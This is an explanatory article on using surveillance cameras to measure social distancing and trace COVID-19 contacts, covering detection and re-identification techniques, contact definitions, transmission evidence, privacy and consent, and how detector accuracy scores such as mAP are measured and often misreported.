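# Tracking Close Contacts in an Epidemic with Surveillance Cameras: Accuracy, Privacy and Consent

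## What camera-based proximity monitoring does

Camera-based proximity monitoring uses software to find people in surveillance video and estimate how far apart they are. Most of the techniques existed before 2020. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments told people to stay 1.5 to 2 metres apart, and cities, employers and researchers used existing cameras in streets and factories to check whether people did so. Some authorities also wanted to use the cameras to find out whom an infected person had met.

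A camera above a pedestrian crossing records two people standing 1.5 metres apart as they wait for the light to change. Software could add them to a count of pairs who stood less than 2 metres apart there that afternoon. It could also trigger a loudspeaker that asks them to spread out. Or, if one of them tests positive four days later, a health department could search the recording for that person and try to identify the other. All three uses start from the same images but need very different amounts of information about the two people.

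### Statistics, warnings and contact tracing

Producing statistics is the least personal of these uses. *Near Real-Time Social Distance Estimation in London* (Walsh, Kesa and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that collected ten-second clips from 912 traffic cameras, detected pedestrians and estimated the distances between them. The team had built the underlying computing system to study air pollution from traffic. The team lowered the video's resolution, which makes faces hard to identify, and deleted each day's roughly 220,000 files after processing. City officials saw the statistics on a web page.

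Transport for London says it made more than 700 changes to streets during the first wave, such as moving bus stops and widening pavements, and that the tool provided key data for those decisions. Walsh and colleagues looked at three places where pavements had been widened. The average estimated distance between pedestrians rose from 1.33 to 1.50 metres at one, from 1.21 to 1.25 at another and from 0.73 to 0.93 at the third. They give no comparison streets, so thinner crowds might account for some of the rise. Decisions about pavements did not require identifying the people who walked on them. VivaCity, a company that used 363 street sensors around the UK to count encounters at under 2 metres for central government, did not need to identify people either.

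Some systems warn people while they are still on camera. Amazon installed 50-inch monitors in its buildings that showed passing employees their own image, with a green circle around anyone who kept 6 feet (about 1.8 metres) from others and a red circle around anyone who did not. The company compared the monitors to roadside signs that show drivers their speed. *COVID surveillance robot* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2021) describes a mobile robot that went to people who were too close together and displayed a message asking them to move apart.

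None of this requires anyone's name. Enforcement may, since a fine or disciplinary letter has to be addressed to someone, but a guard can get the name by asking the person. In a workplace, keeping names out of the software offers limited reassurance, because a manager who watches video of the night shift probably knows everyone on it.

Contact tracing, by contrast, starts with a particular patient. The World Health Organization's *Contact tracing in the context of COVID-19* (2020) defines it as identifying, assessing and managing people whom someone with COVID-19 has exposed, in order to break chains of transmission. To do this with cameras, investigators have to find the patient in the footage, follow the patient's movements, and pick out anyone who came close enough for long enough. They then have to identify those people so that they can be contacted. Cha (2021) reported in *South Korea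 to test AI-powered facial recognition to track COVID-19 cases* that the South Korean city of Bucheon planned a system of this kind.

People confuse the three partly because "monitoring" covers all of them and partly because one installation can serve more than one purpose. Before Amazon built the monitors with the circles, it had analysed footage from its buildings to find crowded areas, which is statistics. The survey *Enabling and Emerging Technologies for Social Distancing* (Nguyen, Saputra and colleagues, 2020) treats alerting people who get too close, gathering data on crowds and violations, and collecting infected people's movements and contacts as separate scenarios.

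### Finding, following, matching and naming a person

Four techniques do the work, and they reveal different things about a person.

Person detection locates people in an image without identifying them. The software draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each person and attaches the label "person" and a confidence score.

Tracking follows the same person from frame to frame in one camera's video. The system in *Monitoring COVID-19 social distancing with person detection and tracking* (Punn, Sonbhadra and colleagues, 2020) gives each person an ID number, which labels only their path through the picture. The software predicts where each person will be next and gives their number to the new box that fits best in position and appearance.

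Engineers call it a distance violation when the software records two people as closer than the set limit. At 25 frames a second, a pair waiting at the kerb for one minute would produce 1,500 violations if the software counted every frame, the same total as 1,500 different pairs who were each too close for a single frame. Cristani, Del Bue and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Visual Social Distancing Problem* that a few brief moments of closeness in a crowd may not deserve any reaction, while particular people who stay close for some time deserve more attention. Software can only recognise prolonged closeness if it keeps track of who is who, which is harder in a crowd.

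Re-identification matches a person seen by one camera to the same person seen by another, usually by appearance, such as clothing and build. When the man in the grey coat leaves the crossing and enters a station, tracking ends at the edge of the first camera's picture, and re-identification has to find him again among everyone in the station. This takes a lot of searching. *TRACER* (2025), which describes a method for guessing the next camera, points out that a system that picks the wrong one has to process that camera's entire feed before trying another. A successful match shows that the man at the crossing and the man in the station are probably the same person, but it doesn't give his name.

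Face recognition identifies a person by comparing their face with stored images. It needs a usable view of the face and a collection of named pictures, such as identity-card photographs. Most of the distance monitors of 2020 did not use it, although it is the technique most people associate with smart cameras.

| Use | Detection | Distance | Tracking | Re-identification | A name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
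| Statistics on crowding and distance | Yes | Yes | Helpful | No | No |
| Live warnings | Yes | Yes | Helpful | No | No |
| Contact tracing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, when people move between cameras | Yes |

Only contact tracing inherently requires a name, but the name in the last column need not come from face recognition. Investigators could also get it from a ticket, a payment record or a colleague who recognises the person's coat.

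### From a video frame to a red line

LandingAI, a Silicon Valley company led by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, published a demonstration of the best-known early tool on 16 April 2020. It was meant for workplaces, and many of the company's customers made goods or medicines and could not send their staff home. The company divided the method into calibration, detection and measurement.

An operator calibrates each camera once. The camera views the ground at an angle, so a metre near the lens fills far more of the picture than a metre at the end of the street, and distances can't be measured directly from the image. To correct for this, the operator selects four points on the ground in the picture and matches them to the corners of a rectangle seen from directly above. The software uses those points to calculate a ground-plane mapping, or homography, a formula that converts any point on the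 ground in the image into a position on a flat map. The operator also sets the scale by specifying what distance on the map equals 6 feet. The method assumes that everyone stands on the same flat surface.

The system then detects people in the video. LandingAI used an existing open-source detector and cleaned up its output with steps such as removing duplicate boxes and applying simple rules based on the fact that people are taller than they are wide.

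The software takes the middle of the bottom edge of each box, where the person's feet should be, and uses the mapping to place that point on the map. It then calculates the distance between every pair of points. If two people are closer than the minimum distance, it highlights both in red and draws a line between them. The pair at the crossing, who are 1.5 metres apart, would be marked under a 6-foot rule but not under a 1-metre rule.

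An error in one step carries into the next. If a litter bin hides one person's legs, the detector may still find the person but draw a box that stops at the waist. The bottom edge of the box is then too high in the picture, so the map places the person further down the street than they are, and the calculated distance is wrong.

The response to a red line depends on who installed the system. At launch, LandingAI was still exploring how to notify people who broke the rule, according to Neatorama's *AI Monitors Social Distancing* (2020). The system in *A Vision-Based Social Distancing and Critical Density Detection System for COVID-19* (Yang, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2021) responds to a violation with a mild sound or light near the people concerned, without singling anyone out. It also keeps totals, such as the number of violations and the density of the crowd, and advises the site manager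 to slow entry when the density passes a threshold. It does not store the video. Punn and colleagues' system, by contrast, saves the frames that show violations, with the time. Neither system uses names, but somebody could later search the saved frames for a face.

The accuracy a system needs also depends on what it outputs. *Automatic Social Distance Estimation From Images* (2021) gives the example of two people who stand 1.9 metres apart while the software puts them at 0.1 metres. The estimate is off by almost 95%, yet the software correctly detects a violation of a 2-metre rule. The same estimate would be useless to a planner who wanted the average distance between people on a pavement, or to a contact tracer who wanted to know how exposed somebody was. A system that detects violations accurately may therefore be unsuitable for either of those purposes.

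### The rush of 2020

Yang and colleagues call LandingAI "almost the first" to introduce such a detector, though London's data collection goes back to 23 March 2020, more than three weeks before LandingAI's announcement. Others followed within weeks. Punn and colleagues, in India, cite the announcement as their motivation and used case counts from 4 May. They chose among three detectors by speed and by mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds objects in images but not how well it estimates distances. The same month, Cristani and colleagues named the problem "visual social distancing" and warned that a system that ignored context would raise so many false alarms, for instance over families out walking, that it would have no benefit.

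By August 2020, *DeepSOCIAL* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2020) had combined detection, ground mapping and tracking on ordinary security cameras, and it also estimated infection risk from people's paths and the rate of distancing violations. *Automatic Social Distance Estimation From Images* observes that most of the academic systems aimed to prevent such violations. Few were designed to find a patient's contacts.

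Companies also developed proximity monitoring, often by adapting software they already had. Privacy International's *AI companies repurpose their software for workplace social distancing monitoring* describes how the start-up Camio adapted a product for catching people who slip through a secure door behind a colleague. Its customers could search for every instance of people standing too close without masks. This goes further than a monitor in a hallway because a search needs a stored record. Amazon planned to install hundreds of its monitors and release the software for anyone to use. Research continued after the emergency, and *Innovation in public health surveillance for social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, from 2024, presents another detector of distance violations.

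### Cameras, phone apps and interviews

Cameras are an alternative to two older or more familiar methods of contact tracing. The first is an interview, in which a health worker asks the patient for the names and details of everyone they were close to while they might have been infectious. *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19 Pandemic* (Alo, Nkwo and colleagues, 2021) notes that this is slow and depends on memory. It also depends on the patient's willingness to cooperate. *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing in the US, 2020* found that two out of three people with COVID-19 either could not be reached or named no contacts. In two North Carolina counties, 35% and 48% of patients named none, and *COVID-19 Contact Tracing in Two Counties* suggests that some wanted to spare their friends quarantine and the work they might lose because of it.

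Phone apps can trace contacts without relying on the patient's memory. In the Bluetooth systems that Alo and colleagues review, people install an app, and phones that come near each other exchange random identifiers and store them. A user who tests positive can upload data, and the system then warns the phones that were nearby. The warning can reach a stranger on a bus whom the patient could not name, but only if both passengers carry a phone with the app and the patient agrees to the upload.

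Camera-based monitoring doesn't require people to carry a device or cooperate, so it also records passengers without phones and patients who would rather not talk. Cristani and colleagues see this as an advantage. They call the approach "non-invasive and mostly non-collaborative" and contrast it with phone tracing, which needs personal data. They cite research in which four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of people in a database of 1.5 million phone users. The comparison is fair for a camera that keeps only the distances it measures, but much less so for a network that follows people from camera to camera, because that network builds up the same kind of trail.

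Camera monitoring also raises a consent objection because it requires nothing of the people it tracks, so they never get a chance to refuse. LandingAI urged customers to use its tool only with informed consent, which an employer can at least ask for. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not ask for consent beforehand in a public street.

A contact-tracing app can warn a contact without anyone learning the contact's name, because the phone that recorded the encounter also delivers the message. A street camera cannot message the people it records, so someone has to identify them first. Even after that, tracers may not reach them. In one American study cited by *Contact tracing strategies for infectious diseases*, a systematic review, tracers interviewed only 31% of contacts; 14% did not answer and 11% had no available phone number, problems that better footage would not have solved.

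## Deciding what counts as a contact

Before software can find close contacts, someone has to define the term. Most of the systems built in 2020 used only the distance between two people. Health authorities also considered time, place or behaviour, and their definitions differed from one outbreak to the next.

When MERS, another coronavirus disease, reached South Korea in 2015, investigators counted anyone who had touched a patient or stayed within 2 metres of one for more than an hour. They revised their definitions as unexpected cases appeared, according to *Strengthening epidemiologic investigation of infectious diseases in Korea*. In 2020, Brunei counted household members and anyone who had spent more than 15 minutes within 1 metre of a patient in an enclosed space, as *Analysis of SARS-CoV-2 Transmission in Different Settings, Brunei* records. The definition in *Relationship of close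 contact settings with transmission and infection*, from Shanghai's Omicron wave, covered unprotected contact of any duration and specified no distance. Tracers in Busan, Korea, used their judgement. *Epidemiological characteristics of and containment measures for COVID-19 in Busan, Korea* reports that they left out people who had talked only briefly with a patient while both wore masks, but included anyone who had eaten at the patient's table.

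Two people who share a lunch table for half an hour, 1.5 metres apart, would therefore be contacts in Busan but not in Brunei. More precise cameras would not resolve this difference. A health department wants to know how likely the second person is to fall ill, and distance is useful only as far as it predicts that.

### Where 2 metres and 15 minutes came from

The distance rules of 1, 1.5 and 2 metres are based on the assumption that the virus travels mainly in droplets, which fall to the ground soon after an infected person breathes them out. *Risk of SARS-CoV-2 transmission by aerosols, the rational use of masks* traces the assumed range of 1 to 2 metres largely to a 1942 publication that used still photography and to research between 1977 and 1982 on RSV, a common respiratory virus. The review also cites newer studies in which droplets travelled up to 8 metres.

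Many authorities defined a close contact as someone who had been within 2 metres of an infected person for at least 15 minutes. *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2023) describes the evidence for that threshold as limited.

People also breathe out much smaller particles, called aerosols, which stay in the air and build up in poorly ventilated rooms. Growing evidence for this airborne route weakened the case for the distance rules. Someone across a stuffy room from a patient may inhale more virus in an hour than someone who brushes past the patient outdoors.

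What people are doing also matters, since speaking increases the release of droplets about tenfold, according to research cited in *Perceiving Humans* (Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi, 2020). In an early outbreak in Washington State, 61 members of the Skagit Valley Chorale attended a two-and-a-half-hour practice. American health officials saw many opportunities for infection there through droplets and shared surfaces. A later modelling study, summarised in *Transmission of Respiratory Viral Diseases to Health Care Workers*, found that too few singers had been close to the first patient for droplets to explain the outbreak.

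Masks reduce the risk at any given distance. *Mask Effectiveness for Preventing Secondary Cases of COVID-19, Johnson County, Iowa, USA* followed 966 people exposed outside their own households. Of the 590 whose encounter involved at least one unmasked person, 151 (26%) tested positive, compared with 47 (13%) of the 376 whose encounter was fully masked. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since people who wear masks may also keep their meetings short.

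There is no risk at any distance unless one of the two people is infectious. In Taiwan, health workers traced 2,761 close contacts of the first 100 patients and found 22 infections that they could analyse. *Contact Tracing Assessment of COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics in Taiwan* reports that all 22 people had first been exposed before the sixth day of the patient's symptoms. A monitor in a warehouse has no information about who is infectious or when their symptoms began, so it marks two healthy packers in red just as it would mark a healthy packer beside a sick one.

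### Seven million contacts recorded by phones

Ferretti and colleagues compared distance and duration with whether people later reported a positive test. They used data from the NHS COVID-19 app, which ran on 13 to 18 million phones a day in England and Wales during 2021 and estimated distance from Bluetooth signal strength. The data covered 7 million contacts whom the app warned between April 2021 and February 2022. These contacts had 23 million hours of exposure in total and reported 240,000 positive tests after the warnings.

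The app divided each encounter into windows of at most 30 minutes and calculated a score for each:

risk score = proximity × duration × infectiousness

The proximity value is constant up to 1 metre and then falls with the square of the distance, so it is a quarter as large at 2 metres as at 1. Infectiousness can be zero, standard or 2.5 times standard, depending on when the meeting took place relative to the patient's symptoms. The researchers scaled the result so that 15 minutes at 2 metres from a patient of standard infectiousness scores 1. The app warned people if any one window scored above 1.11.

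The chance that somebody caught the virus during a window and later reported a positive test rose almost exactly in proportion to the score, by about 0.3 percentage points per unit. At that rate, the traditional threshold of 15 minutes at 2 metres corresponds to roughly 3 reported infections per 1,000 exposures.

Duration was the more important predictor. For short exposures, the chance of a reported infection rose by 1.1 percentage points an hour, and it kept rising more slowly over several days. Half of all contacts lasted 40 minutes or less, but exposures that led to an infection lasted a median of 6 hours, and 82% of them lasted more than an hour. People exposed for at least eight hours in one day, whom the researchers took to be mostly household members, made up 6% of contacts and 41% of transmissions.

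Street cameras are poorly suited to identifying long exposures because they typically record only a few seconds or minutes of an encounter. Long exposures take place in homes, where there are no public cameras and the patient already knows everyone's name. Ferretti and colleagues point out that patients can usually remember how long they spent with somebody, so an interviewer can take duration into account without any technology. Cameras are more useful where strangers or colleagues spend hours together.

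The study's app did not record ventilation, setting or immunity, so the figures are averages over all three. Many infected users never reported a test, which makes the absolute probabilities too low. The data included only windows above the warning threshold, so they contain no direct evidence about people who pass in the street.

Even with good measurements, predictions of which contacts would later report a positive test were only moderately accurate. A method that combined the duration of contact with the local level of infection would rank a contact who reported a positive test above one who didn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More complex machine-learning models hardly improved on this.

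### What investigators saw on restaurant video

Investigators reviewed security video by hand well before anyone proposed automating the process. *Perceived usefulness of COVID-19 tools for contact tracing among contact tracers* describes how Korean tracers use it to check what patients tell them in interviews. A person watching the recording can also note whether somebody wore a mask or looked ill. However, the work is slow, and cameras have blind spots.

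The most closely studied recording comes from a restaurant in Guangzhou, in southern China, where 89 people had lunch on 24 January 2020. One family had arrived from Wuhan the day before. Ten people from that family and two other families, seated at three neighbouring tables, were later found to be infected. Lu, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Outbreak Associated with Air Conditioning in Restaurant, Guangzhou, China, 2020*, thought the direction of the airflow was consistent with droplet transmission. Rule (2020), in a letter with the same title, objected that diners move around and might have touched the same surfaces or gone to the restroom at the same time.

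In *Evidence for lack of transmission by close contact and surface touch*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used video of one lunch to study contacts among 81 diners and 18 staff. Six trained analysts paused the video every second and recorded in a spreadsheet who was facing whom, how far apart they were and what they touched. This produced about 106 hours of individual behaviour. The analysts defined a close contact as a face-to-face interaction at 2 metres or less. Of 11,778 close contacts, only 7 were between diners from different tables, and none of the 7 involved a likely source of the outbreak. About 71% of close contacts lasted no more than 5 seconds.

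Five staff members came into close contact with the likely sources. But no staff member became infected, and neither did any of the 68 diners at the other tables, according to *Probable airborne transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in a poorly ventilated restaurant* (2021). The investigation measured ventilation of only 0.9 litres per second per person. In its tracer gas test and airflow simulation, the area where the first patient's breath would have circulated matched the tables where people were infected. To spread between those tables, the virus would have travelled from just over 1 metre to 4.6 metres, according to *COVID-19: the case for aerosol transmission*.

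Software that listed face-to-face contacts within 2 metres would have flagged five staff members who were not infected and missed all five infected diners from the other two families. A rule based on distance alone might have done slightly better, since some people at neighbouring tables sat back to back.

The case for airborne spread depends on ruling out other explanations, which the video does not do completely. Eight uninfected diners were hidden from the camera, and the analysts estimated distances from seat positions. Some of the five may have caught the virus from relatives after lunch. But at least one person in each family probably caught it in that room, and six people looked for close contact that could explain it and found none.

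In a restaurant in Jeonju, South Korea, investigators combined security video with measurements of air speed and concluded that one diner had probably infected two others, who sat 4.8 and 6.5 metres away. Johns Hopkins' *Evidence of Long-Distance Droplet Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 by Direct Air Flow*, a review of the investigation, cautions that nobody can confirm causation, but adds that the national tracing system found no other likely occasion for transmission among the three and that genetic evidence supports the link. The first patient the authorities identified was probably one of the two infected at the restaurant, so a search of the video for everyone within 2 metres of that patient would have missed the source.

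Closeness still matters, and in some outbreaks it matters most. *Probable close contact transmission in a restaurant in China* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which has the same lead author as the Guangzhou video study, examined an outbreak of the Delta variant. It estimated that diners' exposure through close contact was hundreds of times higher than through long-range airborne spread. People who sat next to the infected diner had more than 1,000 times the exposure of the staff. A distance rule would have worked well for tracing contacts in this outbreak.

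Outbreaks that are studied this closely are also unusual, which is a reason not to treat the ones in Guangzhou and Jeonju as typical of lunches. *The Risk of SARS-CoV-2 Transmission in Community Indoor Settings*, a review that pooled results from many places, found that 27% of contacts caught the virus in outbreak investigations and 11% in contact-tracing studies, though the uncertainty was wide enough that the difference could be due to chance. The review also found no significant differences by ventilation, mask use, distancing or duration. Comparing whole outbreaks is a crude way to look for such effects, so this does little to undermine the phone data.

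### Families, queues and conversations

Cristani and colleagues ask instead why people stand close together. They distinguish the rule of keeping a minimum distance from its purpose of avoiding contagion. Software that measures only distance will raise an alarm when a carer holds an old man's arm, even though a bystander can see that the carer has a good reason to break the rule. It will do the same for parents with children, someone helping a person who has fallen, and two people in full protective equipment.

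One proposal is for the software to separate fleeting closeness, which may be only a measurement error, from persistent closeness, which suggests that people mean to stay together. Closeness can also be widespread, when many people are near one another at the same moment but nobody stays for long, as in an airport corridor.

They then use terms from sociology to classify the gatherings behind these patterns. People in a queue form an unfocused gathering, since only circumstances brought them together, and floor markers may solve the problem. People reading the same timetable share a focus of attention without interacting, so the remedy is to change how they gather around the screen. People in conversation are jointly focused. They chose to stand close and might respond to an alert, unless the group includes children, in which case they are probably a family.

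Each finer distinction depends on technology that is less reliable. Cristani and colleagues say that estimating people's ages efficiently from such images, which would help to recognise families, is still at an early stage. Working out who is related to whom also intrudes further on people's privacy.

Whether a family is a false alarm depends on what the system is for. Filtering out families would improve a system that gives warnings over a loudspeaker, because nobody expects a couple to walk 2 metres apart. It would make contact tracing worse, because families are the most valuable contacts to find. *Contact Tracing during Coronavirus Disease Outbreak, South Korea, 2020* found that 11.8% of household contacts had COVID-19, against 1.9% of other contacts. The classification also concerns people's intentions, which are only loosely related to infection. A silent queue in a closed room is unfocused,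 but everyone in it may breathe the same air for 20 minutes.

Bertoni and colleagues propose a narrower rule, which flags people who appear to be talking to each other. People in conversation tend to arrange themselves around a small empty space that they all face. The software estimates each person's position and the direction of their body, and then checks every pair against three conditions:

- The two people are closer than a maximum distance, which was 2 metres in the tests.
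- Nobody else is standing in the space they share.
- Both are turned towards that space. The software marks a point a short way in front of each person, and the two points have to be close together.

The method was right on 91.5% of 4,328 examples of people from a collection of short videos. About half of the people were talking. When it used distance but not body direction, it was right on only 67%. Part of the gain came from accounting for uncertainty in people's estimated positions, because small errors in position can change the answer.

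A second test, on street scenes, measured only how well the software applies the distancing rule, and did not involve infections. The software judged correctly whether people were breaking the rule in 84% of cases, but the researchers had created the correct answers by applying the same kind of rule to people's true positions. Taking body direction into account reduced the share of people counted as violators from 43% to 37%.

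### Three pairs of people

Suppose a couple walk side by side through a park for half an hour, half a metre apart. Two strangers pass within a metre of each other for two seconds. Two colleagues talk for 20 minutes in an unventilated meeting room, 2.5 metres apart. One person in each pair is infected, with standard infectiousness.

On the phone app's scale, an encounter within 1 metre scores 4 × minutes ÷ 15. Beyond 1 metre, the app divides that figure by the square of the distance in metres. The colleagues' encounter therefore scores 4 × 20 ÷ 15 ÷ 6.25, or about 0.85.

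| Pair | 2-metre rule | Violations at 25 frames a second | App's risk score | Conversation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple, 0.5 m, 30 minutes | Violation | 45,000 | 8 | Probably flagged |
| Strangers, under 1 m, 2 seconds | Violation | 50 | 0.009 | Perhaps flagged for a moment |
| Colleagues, 2.5 m, 20 minutes | No violation | 0 | 0.85 | Not flagged |

Under the 2-metre rule, the couple and the strangers count as contacts, but the colleagues do not. Yet the colleagues have the second-highest risk score, nearly 100 times the strangers'. Their real risk is probably higher than their score indicates, because the score does not account for stale air or 20 minutes of talking. The app would not have warned them either, because their score of 0.85 is below its threshold, but it would have if the infected colleague had been in the most infectious period. Scores this low are extrapolations,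 because the study's data began at 1.11.

The couple have the highest score, which is probably too high for a walk in the open air. If they live together, the walk adds little to their exposure at home, so a warning in the park would protect neither of them.

The conversation rule also misses the colleagues, because they are more than 2 metres apart. It probably flags the couple, since standing side by side counts as a conversational arrangement. It may also flag the strangers as they approach head-on, because the method analyses each frame separately and a single frame cannot show whether two people facing each other are about to stop and talk.

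Changing the settings to a limit of 3 metres and a minimum of 10 minutes would flag the couple and the colleagues and drop the strangers. The longer limit more than doubles the area around each person, so without a minimum time it would add a great many passers-by in a busy street. The 10-minute minimum prevents this, but it requires the software to follow each person without a break for that long. These settings would still not account for ventilation, but a fixed camera always covers the same room, so the operator could measure the airflow once and set a stricter limit where it is poor.

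## Detecting people and reading mean average precision

These rules can flag a pair only if the software has found both people. Researchers usually report how well a detector finds people as a single number, mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100%. Papers on social distancing have given figures as far apart as 42% and 99.8% for closely related detectors, so the number means little unless you know how it was measured.

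A modern detector is a neural network trained on many thousands of pictures in which human labellers drew boxes around the objects. Given a new frame, it proposes many boxes, each with a confidence score. Several boxes usually land on the same person, so most systems keep the one with the highest score and delete any others that overlap it heavily. The operator also sets a cut-off, and the software discards every box that scores below it. A high cut-off leaves fewer mistaken boxes around objects such as litter bins and coat stands, but it also misses more people.

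Three detectors appear repeatedly in the papers of 2020: Faster R-CNN, YOLO ("You Only Look Once") and SSD. Faster R-CNN first picks out regions that might contain an object, then decides what each region shows. YOLO and SSD do both in a single pass, which generally makes them faster.

### How the score works

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with the ones that the labellers drew. They measure the match between two boxes by intersection over union (IoU):

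IoU = area where the boxes overlap ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

Many tests count a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, which is lenient. A box of exactly the right size passes even if it is a third of its width too far to the left. A box that covers only the upper half of a person also passes, although a distance monitor would then put the person's feet in the wrong place.

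Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of people in the picture that it finds. Both depend on the confidence cut-off. Suppose five people are in the picture and the detector draws six boxes. The table ranks the boxes from most to least confident and shows, for each box, what precision and recall would be if the operator kept only that box and those ranked above it.

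| Box | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Right | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Right | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | Right | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Average precision takes the precision at each box that finds another person and averages these values over all five people. The detector never finds the fifth person, who therefore contributes zero:

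(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.68

Mean average precision is the mean of the average precision for each class of object in the test. If "person" is the only class, the two are the same.

The detector scores 0.68, but it finds 80% of people if the operator accepts all six boxes and 60% if the cut-off falls after the fourth, so the score is not the percentage of people found. It also does not measure how many false boxes the operator will see. Ten more wrong boxes at the bottom of the ranking would leave the score at 0.68, but with a low cut-off the system would report ten people who were not there.

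### Choosing a detector in 2020

Punn and colleagues compared the three detectors for their distance monitor. They took 800 photographs labelled "Person" from Open Images, a public collection maintained by Google, and used 640 for training and 160 for testing. They added frames from a street camera in Oxford to make the test harder.

| Detector | mAP | Frames per second | Training iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
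| Faster R-CNN | 0.969 | 3 | 12,135 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.846 | 23 | 7,560 |
| SSD | 0.691 | 10 | 1,200 |

Punn and colleagues chose YOLOv3. Faster R-CNN was the most accurate, but they considered its 3 frames a second too slow for live monitoring, and SSD was slower and less accurate than YOLOv3. However, SSD went through far fewer training iterations than the other two, which might account for part of its low score. They also do not state the IoU threshold used for the accuracy figures.

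Speed matters if a loudspeaker has to sound while people are still standing there, but much less for contact tracing, where investigators search a recording days later. At 3 frames a second, Faster R-CNN would need a little over eight hours to process every frame of a one-hour video, so it could run overnight. A health department that copied Punn and colleagues' choice would be giving up accuracy for speed it did not need.

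To measure distance, the software represented each person by the centre of their box and a depth value calculated from the box's size. It treated two people as too close if the distance between them, calculated from these values, fell below a threshold of 90 to 170 pixels, depending on where they were in the picture. Punn and colleagues chose the range by trial and error and never checked it against distances in metres.

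Their summary figure, the "violation index", divides the number of people who are too close to someone by the number of groups they form, so it is an average group size. A street with one pair standing too close and a street with 50 such pairs both score 2.

### Why one paper reports 99.8% and another 42%

Rezaei and Azarmi built DeepSOCIAL on YOLOv4, the successor to YOLOv3, and trained it on more than 3.7 million labelled examples of people. They tested it on the Oxford footage, which they had kept out of the training. They report a mean average precision of 99.8% in their abstract. However, their results table lists the same figure under "Precision", beside a recall of 97.6%, and they call it accuracy in their conclusion.

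These terms have different meanings. A precision of 99.8% means that 2 boxes in 1,000 are wrong, and a detector could achieve it by keeping only its highest-confidence detections. DeepSOCIAL's recall of 97.6% suggests that it found nearly everyone, but it is still unclear whether anyone calculated a mean average precision.

The comparison with other detectors is harder to trust. The "Precision" column lists 96.9% for Faster R-CNN, 84.6% for YOLOv3 and 69.1% for SSD, and the table gives their speeds as 3, 23 and 10 frames a second. All six numbers match the results of Punn and colleagues, who reported the percentages as mAP scores and used a partly different set of images and a different graphics card. Rezaei and Azarmi write that they ran every comparison on the same hardware, but the match suggests that they reused the older figures. If so, the table does not show how far DeepSOCIAL outperforms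 the other detectors.

The Oxford test also covers less than its size suggests. Its about 150,000 labelled instances of people come from five minutes of video from one camera. Someone who takes 20 seconds to cross the picture counts 500 times. The labels are incomplete, too. Rezaei and Azarmi show people at the edge of the picture whom the labellers left out, and a detector that finds such a person may lose points for it.

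Besides detecting people, DeepSOCIAL treats two people as a couple if they move together within a set distance for a set time, for example less than a metre apart for more than five seconds. It also maps risky areas by adding up people's paths, couples and distance violations. Rezaei and Azarmi leave it to health researchers to decide how much each should count, so the 99.8% is not evidence that the map predicts infections.

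Yang and colleagues worked with the same Oxford footage, but the mAP scores they cite, 42.1% to 42.7% for Faster R-CNN and 41.2% to 43.5% for YOLOv4, come from the papers that introduced the detectors. Those papers tested the detectors on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object. The scores therefore average a detector's performance on people with its performance on other classes, such as toothbrushes and traffic lights.

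The two sets of scores also use different IoU thresholds. The YOLOv4 figures use COCO's main score, which averages the results at ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so a roughly placed box earns only part of the credit. The Faster R-CNN figures give full credit to any box with an IoU of at least 0.5. On the stricter COCO average, the original Faster R-CNN scored only 21.5% to 21.9%, about half as much as YOLOv4, although the two look equally good in Yang and colleagues' paper. In *DensePed-Lite*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored the same Faster R-CNN detector on the same pictures of crowds both ways, and it got 78.6% at a threshold of 0.5 and 49.5% on the stricter average.

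The choice of images can matter just as much. Rahim, Maqbool and Rana (2021), in *Monitoring social distancing under various low light conditions with deep learning*, trained YOLOv4 on images taken in poor light and tested it on 346 frames they recorded at night in a market in Rawalpindi, Pakistan. The model scored 97.84%, more than twice its 43.5% on COCO.

Different versions of Faster R-CNN have produced all of the following scores:

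| Test images | Classes | IoU threshold | mAP | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 photographs and frames from Oxford | 1 | Not stated | 96.9% | Punn and colleagues |
| CrowdHuman (dense crowds) | 1 | 0.5 | 78.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| CityPersons (city streets) | 1 | 0.5 | 60.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| CrowdHuman | 1 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 49.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 80 | 0.5 | 42.1–42.7% | Yang and colleagues |
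| CityPersons | 1 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 36.4% | Wang and colleagues |

A vendor could quote almost any of these figures without lying. They are comparable only if they were measured on the same images and classes, at the same threshold.

### Person detectors in late 2026

Detectors have improved a great deal on COCO since the pandemic. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, updated September 2026), a survey, reports that the largest version of YOLO27 scores 60.4% on the strict average, or 61.2% with larger images. It takes about 2.3 milliseconds per image on a high-end graphics card. The smallest version takes 0.6 milliseconds and scores 42.3%, close to YOLOv4's score in 2020. The largest version of a rival detector, from *RF-DETR* (2025), is almost as accurate, with 59.9% on the strict average and 78.2% at a looser threshold, according to *YOLO26* (2026). With such hardware, nobody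 would have to choose a less accurate detector for its speed, as Punn and colleagues did.

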